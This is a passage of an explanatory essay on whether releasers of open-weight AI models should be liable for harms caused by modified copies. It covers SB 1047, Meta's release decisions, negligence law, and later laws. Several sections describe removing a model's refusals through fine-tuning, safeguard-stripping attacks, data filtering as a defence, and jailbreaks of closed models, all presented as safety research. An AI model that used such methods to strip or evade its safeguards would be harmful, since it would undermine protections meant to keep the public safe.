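Meta was friendlier to SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, which focused on transparency and dropped SB 1047's liability provisions. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and called SB 53 "a step in that direction". This is some evidence that Meta's main objection in 2024 was to liability rather than to regulation as such.

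Meta's political spending suggests a broader hostility to state regulation. In August 2025, it set up a super PAC, a body that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to back Californian candidates who favour AI development. A spokesperson said that Sacramento's regulatory environment could "block AI progress", according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. In September, the month it praised SB 53, Meta launched a second super PAC to oppose what it saw as excessive AI regulation by the states. The two super PACs and a third group from the technology industry had $200 million in combined backing, as Wolffe reported in *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*. Meta's praise for SB 53 may have been sincere, but Meta gave up little by offering it, since the legislature had already passed the bill.

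### Closing the weights and opening them again

Fear of liability does not seem to have been the main thing keeping Meta from releasing its best models openly. In April 2026, long after SB 1047 was vetoed, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. SB 53 did not make releasers liable for what others did with their weights.

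Meta always had commercial reasons for openness. When Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers then standardised on them. He hoped for similar benefits from open models. Such reasons can weaken as models become more expensive and valuable. In 2024, Lee wondered whether training costs might rise so far that even Zuckerberg could not afford to give the weights away.

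Zuckerberg gave a different explanation in a 2025 manifesto, quoted in Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. He cited "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If he meant it, Meta had come to accept part of the argument for SB 1047, that some models are too dangerous to publish. But a company that wanted to keep a valuable model from its rivals could give the same reason.

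Then Meta changed course again. On 10 August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg used the release to call for lower American barriers to open-source AI, so that it could compete better with Chinese models. In early September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of its new Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 15 October it released a much larger open model, with 816 billion parameters, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

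Competition most likely explains Meta's return to open weights. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the new releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. American liability law did not change in a way that would explain why Meta closed its flagship in April and published a large model in October.

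Meta's decisions since 2024 therefore seem to have depended more on commercial interest than on liability. That does not refute Sherman's prediction, since Meta never had to decide whether to publish a model under a law like SB 1047. Under such a law, a large enough legal risk could outweigh good commercial reasons to publish.

SB 1047 probably would not have covered Muse Spark Open, so even that model might not have tested the prediction. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, or short piece of text. At that rate, Meta would have had to train on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly 25 times as many as it used for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can add a lot of computing, but the gap is wide.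 Lee warned in 2024 that developers might become so efficient that the $100 million threshold would leave the bill "toothless".

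## Can a releaser fairly be held responsible for what others do with its weights?

People in California can already sue a company for negligence if its carelessness injures them, and no statute gives AI developers a general exemption. SB 1047 took its standard of reasonable care from negligence law. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

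Suppose a company publishes a model without testing whether it can help someone attack a water system, and an extortionist uses a modified copy to attack one. The company's breach of duty looks fairly easy to prove. Causation is harder, because the victims would have to show that testing would have led the company to hold the model back or make it safer. The company would reply that the extortionist could have used someone else's model.

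It would also blame the extortionist. Another person's crime can relieve a defendant of liability, particularly if nobody could have foreseen it. But under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, it does not do so if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be liable if the stranger steals from the guest.

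In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a radio station whose contest sent teenage listeners racing across Los Angeles after a disc jockey. Two of them forced a driver off the road and killed him. The court upheld the verdict against the station because the station should have expected the contest to lead to reckless driving.

Plaintiffs have had more difficulty holding suppliers liable for deliberate killings. After a gunman murdered eight people in a San Francisco office building in 1993, survivors and relatives sued a company that had made some of his guns. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2001 because of a statute protecting gun makers, which the legislature repealed the following year. New York's highest court also rejected a similar claim in 2001, without relying on such a statute. A releaser has no immunity like the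 one gun makers had in California, but it could still defeat a lawsuit over what others did with its weights.

### Was existing liability already broader?

Wiener argued in a 2024 interview that developers' potential liability under existing law was "profoundly broader" than anything in his bill (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). He was right about who can sue and over what. Any victim can bring a negligence claim over a single injury against a developer of any size, whereas only the Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047's safety duties, and only against developers of the largest models.

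But a broad right to sue helps victims less if they are likely to lose. Today, a victim would have to persuade a court that a releaser owes a duty to strangers harmed by other people's use of its model. SB 1047 would have put the releaser's duties in statute and made clear that "materially enabling" a catastrophe could be enough for liability. That liability would have been narrower but more certain, so it was fair for Wiener to call it modest and for Meta's lawyers to worry about it.

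Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, thought companies underestimated existing law. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that some of them conclude from Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for users' posts, that nobody can sue over software at all. He hoped the familiar words "reasonable care" would remind them of the responsibilities they already had.

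### Strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thought the bill too lenient. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, Weil (2024) argued for strict liability, under which developers of the most advanced models would pay for the harm those models cause even if they were careful. He started from the fact that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Under a negligence standard, a developer can escape liability if nobody had yet thought of the precaution that would have prevented the disaster, whereas strict liability gives it a reason to look for that precaution.

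Courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thought that training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP could meet both conditions. However, American courts have mostly refused to treat handgun sales this way, reasoning that the danger comes from how buyers use the guns, and a releaser would make the same argument about its weights.

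Weil answered the worry about innovation by arguing that a model that does more good than harm should be profitable to build even after the developer has paid for the harm. This argument works much better for a company that sells access than for one that gives its weights away. Start-ups, hospitals and universities would keep most of the benefits of an open model while the releaser paid for all of the damage, so strict liability could stop a release that was good for society overall. Weil accepted that the bill itself might inhibit open-source development and thought the danger justified it. Still, discouraging beneficial releases is a real drawback of his proposal that a negligence standard largely avoids.

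He also noted that a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer long before it had compensated all the victims. He proposed requiring developers to carry insurance and awarding punitive damages for smaller harms that suggested a catastrophe had been likely. An insurer would find it hard to price coverage for an open model, since it could inspect the releaser's tests but not what people were doing with the copies.

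### Matching responsibility to control

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that promote open AI, took the opposite side in a letter to Wiener on 8 August. They accepted that safety is a shared responsibility but wanted the law to divide it according to each party's ability "to either cause or mitigate harms". They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

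The principle is good, but the example is weak because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, and SB 1047 excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. The principle also doesn't exempt releasers. A criminal has the most control over the crime but doesn't intend to use that control to prevent harm. Among the people who might take precautions, only the releaser can choose the training data, test the model before anyone else has it, and decide whether to release it.

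Anthropic's proposal for the bill was close to this principle. The developer would "also share liability" if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, The Nation (2024) reported. The attacker would still be responsible. That seems fair if a releaser can foresee dangerous modifications and do something about them.

### What a releaser can foresee

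Frazier asked Wiener how the developer of an open model could give reasonable assurance that a foreign attacker would not modify it and cause a catastrophe. Wiener gave a thin answer to this question, the hardest about his bill. He said he was "not a technologist", mentioned red teaming (having testers attack the model), and said that Meta claimed to be doing such tests already.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had raised the same problem in June. It doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety up to the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost a third of the computing needed to train the smallest covered model. Its analysts cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. By comparison, OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to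 change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens.

The model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times the 200,000 someone would need to start changing how it behaves. Responsibility would have moved to a fine-tuner only at 30 per cent of the training total, or 3.9 trillion tokens, which is almost 20 million times the amount needed.

These numbers show that changing a model's behaviour takes few resources, but not that giving it a dangerous new ability does. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposed the bill's approach, illustrates the difference in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). The Chinese model Qwen 2 72B generated an answer stating that Taiwan had never been a country. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of its original training time, and the new version's answer described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed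 status. The original training data almost certainly included information about Taiwan's government. Fine-tuning changed the model's answers, but a hundred examples would not teach virology to a model that had never learned it.

Anyone who publishes weights knows that people can remove the safeguards and that some will, so a releaser should judge its model by what the model can do without them. If a fine-tuner uses scarce data and expert help to add a dangerous ability that the model lacked, much more of the responsibility belongs to the fine-tuner. SB 1047's threshold was based only on computing power and money, which are poor guides to who contributed the dangerous ability, so the standard of reasonable care would have had to account for that.

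### Testing the worst case

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to measure what an attacker could add to it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing who could not build such a model from scratch. They removed nearly all of the model's refusals without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept the resulting weights private.

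The modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

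Training the model for hacking made little difference. The small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either field.

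The study is good evidence that a releaser can investigate foreseeable misuse, but weaker evidence that this release was safe. OpenAI was assessing its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the real danger. They also did not modify the rival open models in the same way, which probably made those models look weaker than they were. The hacking results are from 2025 and are of very little use for judging the much stronger agents of late 2026.

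Wallace and colleagues also pointed out a problem with comparing each release with the models already available. Successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level, without any single releaser doing anything that looked reckless. Negligence law would be hard to apply in such a case, because each company could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference.

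Few companies seem to have copied OpenAI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. A releaser that skipped them could say it had followed industry practice, and SB 1047 would have required courts to compare it with its peers. But following industry practice is not a complete defence in negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking radios that could have warned of a storm, although most tugs did not carry radios.

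### Safeguards that survive modification

Testing helps only if a releaser can act on a bad result. The releaser can always decline to publish, but whether it can publish a model that stays safe depends on where the safeguard comes from.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The fuller, two-step version of the filtering used less than 1% of the total computing. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but far worse on questions about the removed material.

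The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. EleutherAI, which had signed the letter to Wiener a year earlier, was one of the organisations behind the work and so helped to show that developers can mitigate some downstream harms after all.

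However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.055% of what the models had seen in training. For the smallest covered models, SB 1047 would have kept the releaser responsible for fine-tuning of up to 30% of the original training, a share more than 500 times as large. O'Brien and colleagues admitted that an attacker who could get this far could cheaply go further. They thought the real obstacle might be getting good data, since the dataset and tests they used had cost others more than $200,000 to make.

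The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and none of the defences survived a combination of attacks. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is probably a poor defence against hacking, because much of what a hacker knows is ordinary programming. OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering doesn't help much either. The company roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well on biology as a comparable model trained without that cut.

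Work published in 2026 has mostly confirmed this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the tenfold advantage of filtering and notes that the best methods for removing knowledge after training withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain how well such safeguards work against real attackers.

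In November 2026, Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published guidelines with the safety organisation Concordia AI that accept much of the case for taking downstream risk seriously. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends that developers assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract from a model, and suspend a release if the risk is unacceptable. It also recommends intermediate steps. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The guidelines are voluntary, but they make it harder for a releaser to argue that nobody could reasonably expect such precautions.

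### Misuse so far

Wallace and colleagues noted that people have published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. Criminals have also used open models, as in Bengio's example of child pornography. A releaser can therefore hardly claim that misuse is unforeseeable.

But it is harder to show that any one release caused an attack when the attacker could have used another model. Attackers can often choose among several open models. Even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around their safeguards), according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI.

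No attack publicly linked to an open-weight model appears to have met SB 1047's definition of critical harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but such a link would be hard to establish. Tse and colleagues note that a developer cannot monitor downloaded copies or trace misuse to its source. A victim might never learn which model an attacker used, let alone who modified it.

### How later laws divide responsibility

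Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they deploy a new model. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), so publishing weights counts as deployment.

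A developer that ignores its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause, as Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Victims still have to rely on negligence law. The published frameworks might help them, since a company that broke its own safety promises would find it harder to claim it had been careful.

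New York's legislature addressed the question more directly in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. As passed, the act counted harm inflicted by another person against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's action was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This test is close to ordinary negligence, and is probably the clearest answer any American legislature has given to releasers worried about liability for what strangers do with their weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it largely along the lines of SB 53.

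Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider itself, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25. But the European threshold rises with the computing used for the original model, while SB 1047's was fixed, so for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP it would be about 3.3 × 10^26, eleven times SB 1047's figure.

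Neither test would cover someone who cheaply strips out a model's safeguards. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach its threshold at first. Its rule also determines who must document and assess a model, not who must compensate victims. A separate EU directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, extends strict product liability to software. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and companies like Meta may well end up in court over whether their free models qualify.

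No court appears to have ruled yet on a releaser's liability for a modified copy of its model. The best-known AI injury cases concern chatbots that companies ran themselves. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the companion service Character.AI over her son's death, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI could have changed that app at any time, which a releaser cannot do with a copy on somebody else's computer.
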